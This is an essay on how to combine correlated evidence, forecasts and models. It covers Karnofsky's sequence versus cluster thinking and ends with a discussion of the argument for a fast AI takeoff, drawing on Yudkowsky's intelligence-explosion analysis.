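Suppose a sound sector always shows all four signs, while an unsound one shows all four during a bubble and none otherwise, and half of unsound sectors are in a bubble. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 2. An investor who starts at even odds and multiplies the four ratios gets 16 to 1, or 94% confidence that the sector is sound. But once the first sign has appeared, the other three are certain to appear too, so the ratio for all four together is still 2, and the investor should be only 67% confident.

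He would do better to look for something a bubble wouldn't produce, such as customers who keep paying full price after the novelty wears off. If 80% of startups in sound sectors have such customers and only 20% of those in bubbles do, this fact has a likelihood ratio of 4 and is stronger evidence than the other four together.

Excitement about AI could mislead people in the same way. An impressive new model might attract investment, draw talented people into the field, shorten experts' forecasts and make an extrapolation look more convincing. Someone who listed these as four reasons to expect a fast takeoff would mostly be counting the new model four times.

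### Selective search

Arguments can also mislead because of who collected them. Suppose twenty independent considerations bear on a claim. Each has a two-thirds chance of favoring the claim if it is true and a one-third chance if it is false, so a favorable consideration has a likelihood ratio of 2 and an unfavorable one has 1/2. An advocate reviews all twenty and presents six that favor his side.

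A listener who takes the six arguments at face value gets odds of 64 to 1 in favor of the claim. But the advocate could almost always have found six if the claim were true, and about 70% of the time if it were false. The fact that he found six therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, which raises a 50% probability to 59%. If the listener then learns that the other fourteen considerations were all unfavorable, the odds become 256 to 1 against the claim, even though none of the six arguments is flawed.

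One participant in the discussion Kokotajlo started handled this informally, by asking what the world would have to be like for these to be the arguments we hear. One of Sinick's readers reasoned similarly about debates. A debater with a strong argument would probably use it, so a case made only of weak arguments is some evidence that nobody on that side has found a better one.

Sinick's advice to list predictions in advance helps because it fixes the number of attempts. If someone writes down six predictions, each with the ratios above, and four come true, the two failures cancel two of the successes and leave odds of 4 to 1. If they had reported only the successes, they would have claimed odds of 16 to 1.

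Asking opponents for arguments helps because they search the same material with the opposite motive. If there are twenty considerations and an opponent who badly wants to win can find only six on his side, the other fourteen must favor the claim, and the odds are 256 to 1 for it. In practice, nobody knows how many considerations there are or how hard the opponent looked. When Sinick's readers offered no new counterarguments about degrees and earnings, they may have had little reason to search.

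### Accumulating evidence and averaging opinions

Suppose six people each give a claim a 67% chance. Their average is 67%, but treating each estimate as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 gives 98.5%. The right answer depends on how the six reached their estimates. If they all read the same report, the last five estimates add nothing, and 67% is correct. If each began at even odds and saw a different, independent piece of evidence, someone who saw all six pieces would be 98.5% confident.

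The result also depends on where they started. If all six began at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, each must have seen evidence against the claim to come down to 67%. Six independent pieces of such evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, lower the odds to 1 to 16, or about 6%.

People who combine forecasts usually choose some form of average. Linear pooling is a weighted average of the probabilities:

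pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights sum to 1.

Geometric pooling raises each set of odds to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. With equal weights, this gives the nth root of the product of the n odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds.

These rules can give very different results when opinions are far apart, as they often are about AI. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, linear pooling gives 25.5% and geometric pooling gives about 9%. If the first person's estimate drops to 0.1%, the linear average hardly changes, but the geometric one falls to about 3%. Geometric pooling therefore gives very confident people a lot of influence, which is sensible if their confidence comes from knowledge but not if it comes from temperament.

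Neither averaging rule can combine six verdicts of 67% into 98.5%, because an average always lies within the range of the opinions being averaged. Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, in that it does not behave like the forecast of someone who knows everything the individual forecasters know.

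### Pushing an average towards the extremes

Forecasters partly correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power k greater than 1. If the pooled odds are 2 to 1 and k is 1.7, the result is about 3.2 to 1.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for moving an average forecast further from 50%. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence supports 97%, a careless forecaster can err upwards by only three points but downwards by far more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. This does not affect the median or, arguably, the average log odds. Second, forecasters know different things. Each is cautious because of what he hasn't seen, and averaging preserves that caution even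 though the group has seen more than any one member.

Satopää and colleagues (2014) report that a logistic regression model led to a rule for extremizing the average log odds. They also report that extremizing improved average forecasts of international events in work by Mellers and colleagues. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The same is true in the thermometer model. If everyone starts from even odds, the right multiplier k is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the equivalent number of independent sources. When the sources are independent, k equals n, which gives full accumulation. When they all repeat one another, k equals 1, which gives plain averaging.

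But somebody has to choose k, and *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives this freedom as a reason for skepticism. Geopolitical forecasters can tune k on hundreds of questions with known answers, but there are no past AI takeoffs to tune it on.

The direction of the adjustment can be just as uncertain. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing more precisely as moving the average away from the prior, the probability before anyone saw the evidence, which need not be 50%. Suppose a group's pooled estimate for a fast takeoff is 20% and k is 1.7. The adjusted estimate is about 9% if the group's prior was 50%, and about 43% if it was 5%. People who disagree about AI tend to disagree about the prior too, so extremizing could widen the gap between them.

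Sometimes a group should instead make its combined forecast less extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) considers when to "anti-extremize" in this way. An obvious case is a group whose members have all read the same few arguments and are all too sure of them.

Simple methods that ignore correlation often work well in practice. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* attributes this to the errors introduced by estimating each expert's skill and correlations. This is much more reassuring for people who average, where ignoring correlation only makes the weights wrong, than for people who multiply likelihood ratios, where it inflates their confidence.

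### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

Everything so far suggests looking for variety. The general principle, which philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis can fail.

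In their model, a scientist uses an instrument to check a prediction of some hypothesis. A reliable instrument is always right, while an unreliable one is a randomizer, which gives positive reports at a fixed rate whether or not the prediction is true. The scientist doesn't know which kind he has.

In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts at 50%. The prediction has a 90% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report at random 20% of the time. Two positive reports from the same instrument raise the hypothesis to 80%, but two from separate instruments raise it to only 77%.

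This happens because the reports are also evidence about whether the instrument is reliable. A randomizer would seldom give two positive reports, so getting two from the same instrument raises the chance that it is reliable from 20% to 76%. With separate instruments, each has given just one positive report, which a randomizer would do more often, so the chance that each is reliable rises only to 46%. When both reports concern the same prediction, a single instrument provides stronger evidence than two if the chance that it is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that a randomizer gives a negative report, exceeds one half. Here the product is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

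Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report can lower confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose the instrument is probably unreliable, and unreliable instruments give positive reports most of the time. The scientist uses the same instrument to check a second prediction, and neither prediction is a strong test of the hypothesis. Another positive report then mainly suggests that the instrument gives positive reports whether or not the predictions are true.

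In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), François Claveau argued that an unreliable source is better modeled as having a fixed bias, so that it errs in the same direction every time, than as a randomizer. With the numbers above, a second report from the same source adds nothing and the hypothesis stays at 65%, while two separate sources still raise it to 77%. This restores the thesis when comparing one source with two fully independent ones. But Claveau also found that, with partly independent sources, a little more independence could sometimes reduce confirmation. In his model this happened only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

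The exceptions looked harder to avoid once Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, modelled sources that test different predictions of the hypothesis. In their model, the thesis can fail even when the sources are probably reliable, and Claveau and Grenier concluded that it is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced Claveau's partial-independence exceptions to an inconsistent measure of independence. Those exceptions disappear under the simpler measure Landes proposed, but the ones Bovens and Hartmann found remain.

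Reliable sources sometimes make mistakes, and biased sources are rarely biased every time. Osimani and Landes allowed for both in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, using the example of drug trials whose sponsors want a favorable result. They found that repeating the same kind of trial is better than varying it only if a positive result from a biased trial would be stronger evidence than one from an unbiased trial. The probability of bias doesn't affect which strategy is better. Their *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* reports that the thesis, which holds that varied evidence is stronger, fails over a considerably smaller range of cases than in the earlier models. Landes and Destercke (2025) found in *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities* that the thesis can also fail for people who use ranges of probability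 instead of exact figures.

For arguments about AI, the exceptions probably matter less than the way in which a commentator is unreliable. If his mistakes are random, a run of arguments that survive checking is evidence of skill, and his next one deserves more trust than a stranger's. But if he settled his view long ago and can always find reasons for it, a listener learns little or nothing from his tenth argument. Claveau's model seems closer to the case of many people who argue publicly about AI risk, because they have held the same general view for years. A listener who has heard several arguments from one of them will usually learn more from someone else.

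## How do sequence thinking and cluster thinking differ?

Sinick wanted to know how several arguments for one claim combine, while Karnofsky had to choose between causes as different as bednets, climate research and campaigns against factory farming. A choice like that can depend on one number that nobody knows, such as how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's. Karnofsky described two ways of handling such numbers in his June 2014 post on the GiveWell blog.

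Sequence thinking uses a single model of the world. A person breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses together imply. Cluster thinking uses several models. The person draws a separate conclusion about the decision from each one, then weighs the conclusions while limiting the influence of any model that is very uncertain. A model can be anything from a detailed calculation to a crude comparison with similar plans that went badly.

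### Vaccines or space colonies

Karnofsky compared two imaginary charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that people will one day colonize space. He used letters for the costs and benefits, but the comparison is easier to follow with made-up numbers.

Suppose Charity A appears to save a life for $5,000. A sequence thinker halves the estimated benefit because the evidence may be overstated, then halves it again in case the organization is not very competent, which raises the estimated cost to $20,000 per life. Now suppose Charity B spends $1 million a year and thereby raises the chance of space colonization by one in a trillion. If colonization is worth as much as saving 10²⁰ lives, Charity B saves the equivalent of 100 lives per dollar.

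The sequence thinker discounts this second estimate far more heavily. In Karnofsky's example, the sequence thinker cuts it by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and by another 95% because charities like A have a better track record. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000. Charity B still saves a life for $80, so the sequence thinker chooses it.

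With these discounts, B wins whenever its original estimate is more than 2,000 times A's. If the sequence thinker had valued colonization at 10¹⁶ lives, B's cost would have been $800,000 per life and A would have won easily. Nobody knows the right value to within a factor of 10,000, so the choice depends on a guess about the distant future and hardly at all on what the donor knows about the two organizations.

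A cluster thinker considers the same facts, including both calculations, and chooses Charity A.

| Consideration | Sequence thinking | Cluster thinking |
|---|---|---|
| B's calculation is speculative | Cuts B's estimate by 95% | Limits how much the whole calculation can count |
| A seems better run | Cuts B's estimate by 75% and A's by 50% | A separate point for A |
| Experts seem to prefer A | Cuts B's estimate by 80% | A separate point for A |
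| Charities like A have a better record | Cuts B's estimate by 95% | A separate point for A |
| B comes out ahead after all the cuts | Decides the matter | One point for B |

The limit on an uncertain argument's weight applies however large its claim is. Karnofsky wrote that a very uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty should get no more weight than one that it is 10 times as promising. He admitted that the results can look strange, since the impression that A is the better organization might count as much as a claim that organization B's goal is 200 billion times as important.

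Beckstead thought this went too far. He argued that one speculative reason to fear that an action could cause a nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh three solid reasons for the action, such as that refusing would be rude. He also worried that, under this approach, a superbly run opera charity might beat an average vaccination charity. Karnofsky replied that certainty limits an argument's weight but doesn't determine it. An extremely uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and a highly certain one can be overwhelming. The vaccination charity would then beat the opera charity, because it is fairly certain that vaccines matter more. But the fear of a meltdown could outweigh the other reasons only if it were at least moderately well founded, so the two still disagreed about very speculative dangers.

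### Robustness and normality

Karnofsky used "robustness" to mean roughly the chance that a view would stay the same if he had more information, more perspectives and more intelligence, or that a model's conclusion would survive improvements to the model. He said there was plenty of room to sharpen this definition. Robustness is different from precision. A spreadsheet can give the cost of saving a life to the nearest dollar and still be fragile, as GiveWell's early estimates were. The belief that childhood vaccines do a lot of good is vague but unlikely to change.

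A cluster thinker has to judge how robust each model is, and that judgement can be wrong. Karnofsky gave the example of Marxism, which a committed Marxist may consider his most robust model. The Marxist could then be a consistent cluster thinker and still base all his conclusions on Marxism.

The two styles agree when a calculation is robust enough. An engineer working out whether a bridge will hold a truck doesn't need to balance the result against what bridges usually do. Outside views are uncertain too, because experts are sometimes wrong and long trends sometimes end. A good enough calculation will therefore outweigh them in either style.

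Cluster thinking often comes with another rule, regression to normality, under which an argument needs more robust support the stranger its practical implications are. One way to apply the rule is to include "conventional wisdom is correct and what seems normal is good" among the perspectives. Karnofsky thought the connection with cluster thinking was loose, and a person could limit the influence of uncertain arguments without favoring normal behavior. He also acknowledged that the rule can protect bad conventional beliefs. He thought people in effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible, regressed to normality too little, and most other people did it far too much.

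### Two common misreadings

Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking produces better decisions, not that it produces more accurate beliefs. The cluster thinker who chose Charity A has reached no conclusion about how likely space colonization is or how good it would be. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), Karnofsky's technical supplement to the post, gives a simpler example. Someone who can buy Apple shares at half the market price can be confident it's a good deal without knowing where the price will go. Similarly, a funder who declines to act on an argument about AI hasn't necessarily judged the danger small.

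He also called it highly flawed to treat an uncertain probability as a low one, though some readers had taken this approach from his earlier posts. A very uncertain probability might deserve to be treated as high, depending on the other perspectives. He had long considered work on global catastrophic risks promising, partly because of the rule of thumb that people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of. He also accepted that an action can be worthwhile if its odds of success are hard to estimate but clearly above some level. Beckstead had argued something close to this in 2010.

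The supplement addresses a different mistake. Suppose a donor hears that a gift will save 10⁵⁰ future lives, and feels too unsure of himself to give this less than a one in a million chance. Multiplying the two gives 10⁴⁴ expected lives, so his wish to avoid overconfidence has made him sure that the gift is enormously valuable. He also can't apply this minimum probability to every strange claim, because if ten million mutually exclusive claims each had a one in a million chance, their probabilities would add up to 1,000%.

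People often test how likely someone really thinks a claim is by asking what odds he would bet at, but Karnofsky thought this test fails for extreme claims. He would hesitate to offer anyone million-to-one odds against a flying spaghetti monster behind his head, because the possible loss is so large. But he wouldn't take the other side of the bet either, so we can't infer from his reluctance how likely he thinks the monster is.

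### Why limit an argument that seems sound?

One misjudged or missing step can ruin a long calculation, such as Hanson's ten steps on cryonics. Karnofsky thought that such errors mostly make unusual plans look better than they are, because planners overlook some necessary conditions and overestimate the chance of meeting the rest. Correcting the errors would usually bring people back towards normal behavior. This is plausible for plans but less so for dangers, because someone estimating a risk can also overlook ways for things to go wrong. Correcting that mistake makes the risk look larger.

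Karnofsky next imagined a drunk man who has thought of an excellent reason to jump from a height. The man could discount the reason because he is drunk, but he would still be drunk when deciding how much to discount it. A firm limit on strange arguments protects him whatever the argument is. Karnofsky conceded that the comparison is less apt for people who reason unusually well. But he thought people easily overrate their own reasoning, especially if they judge others by how well they argue rather than by what they achieve.

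He also expected most of a donation's good to come from effects that nobody had listed. A model built from listed outcomes omits these effects, but he thought people can often predict them using cruder guides. Expert opinion, for instance, often indicates which way arguments he hasn't yet considered will point. People who break ordinary moral rules for a larger purpose often cause harm they didn't foresee, so he wanted a more robust case for the end when the means were worse.

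Karnofsky's last main reason came from financial markets. An amateur who thinks a stock is cheap should usually assume that professional traders know better, however large the profit he has calculated. Karnofsky extended this to any subject a person knows little about. The presumption weakens as the person learns more, so it applies mainly to outsiders. It also requires that enough capable people have already studied the question. In 2014 very few people worked on AI risk, so outsiders had few informed people to defer to.

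Karnofsky had other reasons for favoring cluster thinking, including a claim about what successful forecasting systems do. He also thought sequence thinkers spend too much time debating one or two huge unknowns, such as the value of space colonization, which are often the hardest to learn anything about. Cluster thinkers can improve a decision by learning about any of several smaller questions.

### What sequence thinking is for

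Karnofsky nevertheless wrote that the world has a greater need for more sequence thinking than for more cluster thinking. Anyone who always weighs an idea against expert opinion and custom will rarely reach a new one, so people need a way to see where an argument leads before they weigh it against convention. Sequence thinking also helps people notice when one problem is vastly bigger than another.

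Sequence thinking is also easier to discuss. Someone who lays out a chain of steps lets others see exactly which step they disagree with, whereas a cluster thinker may be unable to list their reasons. Karnofsky's impression was that sequence thinkers ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it better, while cluster thinkers tend to have sensible opinions early on but improve less with study.

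He had also made mistakes by giving such arguments too little weight. At first he resisted the idea that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, the idea that freer movement of workers could bring large gains, and the views of people concerned with the long-term future about which catastrophes are most worrying. All three looked to him like naive chains of logic, but he came to regard them as extremely important after learning that their supporters had done more research than he had realized. An outsider often can't tell a careful chain of reasoning from a careless one, and someone who applies the limit too early may never find out which kind it was.

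He used sequence thinking to explore ideas and cluster thinking to choose between them, but he made an exception for some new ideas. He thought most new ideas are flawed but contain something valuable, so it can make sense to start or fund an organization based on one, provided that the organization will test and improve the idea and doesn't get in the way of better options. He started GiveWell expecting to be wrong about many things. Its early recommendations did less good than it had estimated, but donors who followed them helped it grow and improve. A large funder can even support several causes whose justifications contradict one another. On this view, someone could fund research on AI risk without accepting the case for a fast takeoff.

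Karnofsky knew that cluster thinkers can be maddening to argue with. He would sometimes tell people that he saw no problem with their reasoning but wasn't giving it much weight. He advised them to make the argument less uncertain. They could find better evidence for a number both sides already accepted, or a separate line of reasoning that led to the same conclusion.

### A formula for combining models

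The supplement begins with two bets that each pay $100. The first pays if a fair coin lands heads, and the second pays if a business goes public. An investor who knows little about the business guesses that the chance is 60%, then lowers it to 50% to be cautious. Both bets have an expected value of $50, so they are equally good by the usual calculation. Karnofsky wanted a way to treat the second one with more suspicion.

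He supposed that each of a person's models gives an estimate, e, of the value of some action. If someone corrected a model by adding what it leaves out, the estimate would move by an unknown amount. He called the typical size of this movement u, the model's uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the corrected estimate. If the errors follow bell curves and are uncorrelated, a standard way of combining the models gives

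combined estimate = (e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + … + eₙ/uₙ²) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + … + 1/uₙ²)

Doubling a model's uncertainty therefore cuts its weight, relative to the others, to a quarter. A reader, Colin Rust, later pointed out that the bell curves aren't essential. As long as the errors are uncorrelated and have finite variance, no other weighted average has a smaller variance. The errors do have to be uncorrelated, as Karnofsky added in a note.

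Suppose the $50 the investor calculated for each bet is all profit, but his record suggests that his bets lose $20 on average, give or take $20. His calculation for the coin has an uncertainty of only $5, and combining it with his record gives an expected profit of about $46. His calculation for the business has an uncertainty of $60, and combining it with his record gives an expected loss of $13. He should take the first bet and refuse the second, although he calculated the same profit for both.

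Karnofsky used the same reasoning against Pascal's Mugging. If an estimate is so uncertain that it is nearly as compatible with one value as with another, adding it to the other models barely changes the overall conclusion. A person can therefore refuse to pay the mugger without first assigning his story an extremely small probability.

### When the models contradict each other

Beckstead tried the formula on two models of the same action. One gives a value of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and the other gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The numerator is 1,000/10² + 10,000/100² = 11, the denominator is 1/10² + 1/100² = 0.0101, and the combined estimate is about 1,089. He thought the estimate should have been much closer to 10,000, since on the second model the value is almost certainly far above 1,000.

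Karnofsky thought 1,089 was reasonable. He replied that the second model is very confident that the value is high, but the first is "enormously more confident" that it isn't. He thought the result seemed wrong only because the two ranges barely overlap, which is strange.

His answer follows from his assumptions, but it is about nine standard deviations from the first model's estimate and 89 from the second's, so neither model supports it. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt had a better suggestion. He argued that when two confident models give radically different answers, the truth probably doesn't lie in between. Instead, one of the models is badly wrong, and the person should look for the mistake. Karnofsky agreed that looking for the mistake is often useful.

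Beckstead proposed weighting each estimate by the probability that its model is correct. If the second model has a 10% chance of being correct, this gives 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,900. But if the second estimate were 10 billion, the result would be about 1 billion, and one huge, uncertain estimate would again determine almost all of it.

Karnofsky accepted that Beckstead's method is right when exactly one of the models can be true. He meant his own formula for models that are different ways of looking at the same question, such as an expert's opinion of a charity and an estimate of its cost per life saved. Whether his formula applies to AI therefore depends on which kind of model people are using. A model in which AI improves itself explosively and one in which economic growth continues as usual seem mutually exclusive, and an average of the two describes a future that neither predicts.

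The formula also lacks the limit that Karnofsky described in his post. If Beckstead's second estimate rises from 10,000 to 10 million while its uncertainty stays at 100, the combined estimate rises from 1,089 to 100,000. An extreme estimate has a limited effect only if its uncertainty grows at least as fast as the square root of the estimate. This further assumption is often realistic, because people usually reach astronomical figures by multiplying guesses together, but someone who claims such a figure with high confidence will reject it.

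### Medians and means

Cotton-Barratt also found that Karnofsky had presented medians as expected values in the supplement's worked example, which combines three models. The two can be very different when there is a small chance of an enormous outcome. For example, the median payout of a lottery ticket is zero because most tickets win nothing, but the average payout is more than zero.

Karnofsky replied that he and Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the example with him, had known this but neglected to mention it. They had deliberately used distributions with a large chance of extreme values, so that nobody could say they had got their result by ruling such values out. This made the means unrealistically high. Cotton-Barratt thought the example misled people instead of clarifying anything. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and posted both sets of figures.

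| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 22,545 | 156,373,660,163 |
| Model 2 | 1,456 | 2,463 |
| Model 3 | 512 | 2,495 |
| All three combined | 961 | 5,289 |
| Combined, with a more robust model | 6,569 | 11,674 |
| Combined, with a wilder and less certain model | 896 | 5,310 |

In the posted figures, the means support the same conclusion as the medians, though Cotton-Barratt doubted this. Making a model wilder and less certain hardly changes the mean or the median, while making one more robust raises both a good deal.

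Most of this result comes from the rule for combining the models. A plain average of the three means is about 52 billion, roughly ten million times the combined mean in the table. Karnofsky had instead taken the geometric mean of the three probability distributions, a method related to the pooling rules that forecasters use, and Cotton-Barratt wasn't convinced this was the right choice. So the example illustrates how an uncertain model can lose its influence without showing that it should.

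Cotton-Barratt also noticed that a person can shift the result by adding a slight variation on a model they already have. If one model gives 10 and an equally uncertain one gives 0, the formula gives 5. Adding a near copy of the first model raises this to 6.7, although the person has learned almost nothing. Karnofsky agreed that a better version would account for how much the models depend on one another, and said that his simple version exaggerated how much robustness each extra model adds.

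He never meant people to make decisions with the formula, and it is unclear where they would get the uncertainties. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a 2019 essay by a former GiveWell analyst, examines this difficulty. Under the optimizer's curse, someone who compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, because an option can rank first by being overestimated as well as by being good. The disappointment grows with the uncertainty of the estimates.

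Karnofsky's formula corrects an estimate by moving it toward the typical value, and moves it further when the estimate is more uncertain. If options of some kind are typically worth about zero, give or take 10, then an estimate with an uncertainty of 10 should be halved, and one with an uncertainty of 30 should be cut to a tenth. But the analyst thought people seldom have the data to choose such numbers. Karnofsky had argued in earlier work that intuition often makes this correction better than a formal calculation does. The analyst replied that anyone who had a prior in mind could do the calculation, and that Karnofsky was recommending ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name. The essay drops the formula but keeps the main practical advice of cluster thinking, which is to prefer options that look good under several different models.

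### Rationalization and uneven comparisons

Karnofsky had noticed that intelligent cluster thinkers often give a single unconvincing reason when asked to explain their views. He suspected that they were weighing many considerations that they couldn't easily put into words. Helen Toner, who later served on OpenAI's board, replied that this looks very much like rationalization, in which a person whose argument fails produces another. She asked how anyone could tell the difference.

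Karnofsky said it was often hard and that he made mistakes in both directions. Until he could decide, he gave the person's view an intermediate weight. He wanted sequence thinkers to be slower to dismiss people who seemed credible for other reasons.

Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself. Someone with ten arguments can lose one and still feel secure because of the other nine, and critics rarely have the patience to refute several at once. He suggested that a cluster thinker should re-examine the remaining arguments whenever one is seriously weakened. This is good advice if the arguments came from the same source or the same way of thinking, because the failure of one is then evidence against the others. Karnofsky agreed about the danger, and added that people can rationalize with sequence thinking too, but that its openness makes them easier to catch if they ask for criticism.

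Carl Shulman, who studied catastrophic risks, doubted that sequence thinking explained the enormous differences in estimated value between causes. He thought they often arise because people look for the largest possible benefits of one cause but not of another. In Karnofsky's example, the sequence thinker counts benefits to distant generations for space research but only the children saved for vaccines. Vaccines also affect later generations, since those children will grow up, work and have descendants, and healthier countries may develop faster. Shulman argued that if people made the most ambitious case for every leading cause, the estimates wouldn't differ by ten orders of magnitude.

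Karnofsky agreed that this would bring the estimates closer together, but he couldn't say by how much, because the long-run effects of bednets are also a guess, and reasonable people's guesses vary enough to outweigh everything else. He also said that cluster thinking had made him skeptical of such huge differences before he had considered the long-run effects of ordinary charities. If Shulman is right, this supports using cluster thinking as a shortcut, since it led Karnofsky to a sound conclusion before he knew the reason for it. But once people know the reason, they can correct the calculation directly. Robert Wiblin raised a separate worry, that cluster thinking rarely fails but does so in the cases that matter most.

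### Is the distinction clear?

Even in 2014, pure examples were hard to find. Karnofsky had said that the Copenhagen Consensus, which ranks ways of helping the world by costs and benefits, took a noticeably different approach from GiveWell's. Ben Todd objected that a panel of leading economists makes the final ranking and often departs from the calculated order, which looked to him like cluster thinking. Karnofsky replied that few if any examples are purely sequence thinking, but that this one came about as close as any because nearly all of its published reasoning concerned the calculations.

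GiveWell's own work can be just as hard to classify. In 2022 McGuire, Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, examined its estimate of how much treating children for parasitic worms raises their later incomes. GiveWell assumed that the gain lasts for 40 years without shrinking. The main study's data suggested that it shrinks by about 12% a year, which would reduce the total benefit by 60%. GiveWell's staff replied, among other things, that they had already cut the study's effect by 87%. McGuire and colleagues understood that GiveWell had chosen this figure to bring the result down to a plausible size, and would have made a smaller cut if it had included the decline.

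A percentage cut inside a calculation is formally sequence thinking. But if someone adjusts the cut until the answer looks plausible, it works like cluster thinking, because a general sense of what is normal overrides the calculation. McGuire and colleagues objected that people shouldn't change one part of an estimate to cancel out a correction to another. GiveWell conceded that it had given the decline too little weight, but argued that the starting value should be higher, in which case the benefit falls by only 10–30%.

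When a reader raised Karnofsky's distinction in the discussion that followed, one of the three authors didn't see how the two styles differed. The author argued that everyone has to do both, because every cost estimate combines several assumptions and a sensible person considers various kinds of evidence for each. Another reader replied that an estimate of 1 might have a plausible range from 0 to 2, or from −99 to 101. An ordinary expected value calculation treats these cases the same, while cluster thinking treats them differently. This seems a fair answer, and it places the difference in how people treat uncertainty, not in how many kinds of evidence they consult.

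The meanings of the terms have also changed. One effective altruist complained of meeting people who saw no point in a modest policy success unless a second, harder goal was also achieved, and called this sequence thinking. A critic replied that a single model can include the benefits of the modest success. These people had wrongly assumed that an argument was conjunctive, which is a mistake about the world that either style allows.

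Another critic pointed out that combining predictions is different from combining decisions. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 1% chance of being right, and under that model a project has a 10% chance of saving a billion lives. Otherwise, they expect the project to save no one. Averaging the predictions gives the project a one in a thousand chance of success, or a million expected lives saved. The extreme model stops dominating the decision only if the person instead combines the actions that each model favors and limits how much weight that model gets. Evidence that averaged predictions are accurate therefore doesn't show that people should limit the weight of extreme models when they make decisions.

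## How does each style treat the argument for a fast takeoff?

The argument for a fast takeoff is a chain of claims about something nobody has yet seen, so the two styles treat it very differently. It has five steps:

1. AI systems come to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Their discoveries make the next systems better at that research.
3. Their ability grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of further discoveries.
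4. Limited computing power and slow experiments don't hold them back much.
5. One project gets far ahead before rivals or governments can respond.

The first four steps are enough for a fast takeoff. The last step adds that one project leaves everybody else behind, which Yudkowsky expected in 2008 and Hanson did not. No step concerns whether the result is good or bad. Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that this would depend strictly on the AI's goals.

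### Does the feedback grow or die out?

Most of Yudkowsky's report is about how much an AI gains when it uses each improvement to find the next. He introduces this problem by describing the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of only 1.0006, and its output took two minutes to double because a few of the neutrons came out late. With the same k but no late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

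Yudkowsky used k as a metaphor for the return an AI gets on its own improvements. If k is well below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress stalls. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, until the world economy takes between a month and a year to double. He took this to be roughly Hanson's view. If k is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, the result is an intelligence explosion.

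His main evidence for a high k came from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence had been far harder than the last, the later stage should have taken far longer. Natural selection is also a crude process that relies on random mutation, so he expected a mind that understood its own design to do better.

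This is some evidence that intelligence didn't get much harder for evolution to improve as it approached the human level. It is weaker evidence about what happens above that level, or about how hard the same gains are for engineers. Yudkowsky accepted that the difficulty almost certainly differs between evolution and engineers, but he knew of no reason why it should rise sharply just after AI matches people.

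He also gave a deliberately naive calculation about computer chips. Suppose human engineers, who always think at the same speed, double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the second doubling would take 9 months and the third 4.5 months, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe this figure, and concluded only that research should go much faster once researchers can use their results to speed up their own thinking.

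Some evidence in Yudkowsky's report counts against a fast takeoff. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. If he is right, exponential growth in research has produced roughly constant progress. He suspected that large numbers of researchers work together badly, a problem AI might not have. But he admitted that later discoveries may be harder to make, and AIs doing research would face that problem too.

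### Would one project pull ahead?

Yudkowsky's argument for the last step depends on whether knowledge spreads. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, partly because China could easily import knowledge that richer countries already had. But chimpanzees never caught up with our ancestors, because they couldn't acquire the genes behind each improvement in the human brain.

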